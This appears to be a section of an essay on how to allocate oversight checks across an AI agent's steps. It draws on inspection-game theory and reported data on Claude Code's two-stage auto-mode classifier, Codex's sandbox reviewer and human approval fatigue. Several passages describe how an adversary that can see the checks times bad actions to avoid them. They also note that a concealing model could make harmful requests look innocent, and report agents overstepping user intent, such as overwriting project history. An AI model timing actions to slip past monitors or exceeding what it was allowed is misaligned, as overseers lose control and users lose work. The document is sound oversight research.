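These figures assume that the opponent can't tell whether the supervisor has already used the check. In Dresher's game, the opponent can count the inspections and knows when the inspector has run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. If all events matter equally and the opponent faces no extra penalty for getting caught, an inspector with m inspections left for n events should inspect the next one with probability m/n. This is the same as picking m of the events at random, so uniform checking is the best policy when every step has the same stakes. With two checks for ten steps, a single violation would still succeed 80% of the time.

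The best way to divide the budget changes if the opponent loses as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding. With one check for three equally important steps, the opponent can wait for the check to pass and then act without risk. If the check is equally likely to fall on each step, it comes before the last step two times in three, so waiting works that often. Von Stengel's solution puts the check on each of the first two steps with probability 0.25 and on the last step with probability 0.5, so waiting works only half the time.

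An opponent who can see the checks would also do better in the run with losses of 10, 4 and 1. The opponent could wait through the first step, then act at the second if the supervisor has already used the check, or at the third if not. This raises the expected loss from 2.86 to 3.14. Supervisors therefore have a reason to hide which steps they check.

### Wrong estimates and imperfect checks

The schedule depends on the supervisor estimating the losses correctly. Suppose a bad action at the third step would cost 6 instead of 1. An opponent who knows this will act at that step, which the supervisor never checks, and cause a loss of 6. With correct estimates, the supervisor could have limited the expected loss to 3.87. Uniform checking would have done worse than the mistaken schedule, at 6.67, because it checks the first step less often. But if the supervisor had the order backwards, and the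 loss of 10 belonged to the third step, the loss would be 10 under the schedule and still 6.67 under uniform checking. In a three-step run, uniform checking limits the expected loss to two thirds of the largest loss, whichever step that loss belongs to.

Checks also miss some bad actions, and the less reliable they are, the more the supervisor should concentrate them on the step with the largest loss. If a check catches a bad action with probability d, the formula becomes q = (1 − v/L)/d, capped at 1. At d = 0.8, the supervisor should check the first step with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.18, for an expected loss of 3.43. If d is 0.6 or less, the supervisor should always check the first step, because even constant checking leaves it at least as attractive as the second.

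Checks can also be more reliable at some steps than at others. If a check catches 30% of accidental errors at the first step and 90% at the second, the second step is the better one to check, because 0.9 × 4 is more than 0.3 × 10. A wrong diagnosis early in a run may be much harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database, which makes an early check less valuable.

Supervisors can also choose how long to spend on a check. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector who divides effort between two parties. If each additional unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspector should put everything into one party chosen at random. If each adds less, the inspector should divide the effort between the two. Suppose one minute of reading catches 10% of bad actions and two minutes catch 50%. Dividing two minutes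 between two equally important steps catches 10%, while spending both on a randomly chosen step catches 25%. A supervisor who must read a lot of background to understand a step should probably make fewer, longer checks.

### A cheap check before a costly one

A supervisor often has enough budget to check every step quickly and a few carefully. Suppose a run has 200 steps, a careful check uses 10 units of the budget, and a quick one uses 0.2. Checking every step carefully would use 2,000 units. Checking every step quickly uses 40, and if those checks flag 10% of the steps, checking those 20 carefully uses another 200, for a total of 240.

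For the same 240, the supervisor could carefully check 24 random steps, or 12% of the run. If the careful check is perfect, the two-stage system is better whenever the quick check flags more than 12% of the bad steps. But the careful check only covers steps that the quick check flags, so if the quick check flags 80% of the bad steps, the whole system can't catch more than 80%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a two-stage check in place of human approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files skip the check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. For most other actions, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again and reasons before deciding.

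| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the data leaks were 1,000 artificial cases. The overeager actions were 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

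The second stage nearly eliminated false alarms, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. A two-stage system therefore misses any dangerous action that the quick first stage doesn't flag or the careful second stage wrongly clears. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

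OpenAI's Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer rejected seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of them, which left three for the user. In a test on artificial overeager actions, the reviewer caught 90.3%. It doesn't see harm done inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could also make a harmful request look innocent.

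### How people oversee agents now

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who approved everything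 quickly may have reached more prompts.

If fatigue does explain much of it, a supervisor can't freely divide human attention like a fixed budget, because each additional prompt may make the next check less reliable. Asking about harmless steps could then reduce the protection at dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

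Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn may contain many steps.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, and the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

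### Preventing harm or saving the task

A supervisor who mainly wants to prevent irreversible harm should check actions that change the environment before the agent carries them out. Foster similarly points out that spending limits may take effect only after an agent has done something it can't undo. There may be few enough irreversible actions to check them all. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step run would contain fewer than two on average, although an agent that handles customers' email all day would have many more.

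A supervisor who wants the task to succeed may need to check much earlier. When researchers restarted failed coding runs, they found that the agent had often lost most of its chance of success while it was still reading. In the invented time-zone repair, the wrong diagnosis caused the largest loss of prefix value in the run, far larger than the loss from the edit that followed. If the supervisor measured losses as irreversible harm instead, the diagnosis would have a loss near zero and the formula would assign it no checks.

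Permission systems are built to prevent harm and are poorly suited to catching a wrong diagnosis. An agent doesn't need permission to draw a conclusion or read another file. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the automatic check's input so that the agent can't use them to win approval, but this removes the reasoning where a misunderstanding would first appear.

Plans may be a better place to catch misunderstandings. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. These rates don't show how many of the rejected plans would have failed, but they suggest that people use their judgement more when an agent asks about its whole approach than when it asks about a single command. Changing a plan also takes little work before the agent has started on it.

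### The case for uniform coverage

Every selective schedule relies on an assumption about where errors occur, and that assumption may be out of date. A supervisor who learned from the Terminal-Bench runs to check only early steps would have missed many of the later errors that newer models made on SWE-Bench Pro. Spreading some checks across all steps gives the supervisor a chance to catch unfamiliar failures.

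How much coverage a supervisor needs also seems to depend on the system. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tested how many stages of a failed run need to be observed to find where it went wrong. For Magentic-One, a team of agents with a coordinator, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. For BFCL, a set of tasks in which an agent makes a chain of tool calls, observing more stages helped. Full observation was a weak baseline, however, since even the best results identified the correct step less than 40% of the time.

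Random checks are also the simplest way to measure how often an agent goes wrong. If a supervisor checks only suspicious steps and finds that a tenth of them are bad, the supervisor still doesn't know the error rate in the rest of the run. An outside auditor has the same problem with examples a developer has selected. In the 200-step run, carefully checking nine random steps from the 180 that the quick check didn't flag would raise the total inspection effort from 240 to 330. Over many runs, those checks would show how many bad steps the quick check misses.

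Rare errors require large samples. If one step in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 300 steps will contain no bad ones 74% of the time. An automatic classifier can process far more steps than a person, but its mistakes affect the estimate. Anthropic notes that sampling individual tool calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them, so a supervisor who wants to know what share of runs go wrong should sample whole runs.

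A supervisor can check some steps more often than others and still get an unbiased estimate by dividing each error by the probability of checking its step. An error found at a step with a 5% chance of a check then counts as 20. This works only if every step has some chance of a check. In the three-step example, the best schedule against an opponent never checks the third step, so the supervisor would never learn that the loss there was 6 instead of 1. Checking the three steps with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 would fix this and raise the expected loss against the opponent only from 2.86 to 3.00.
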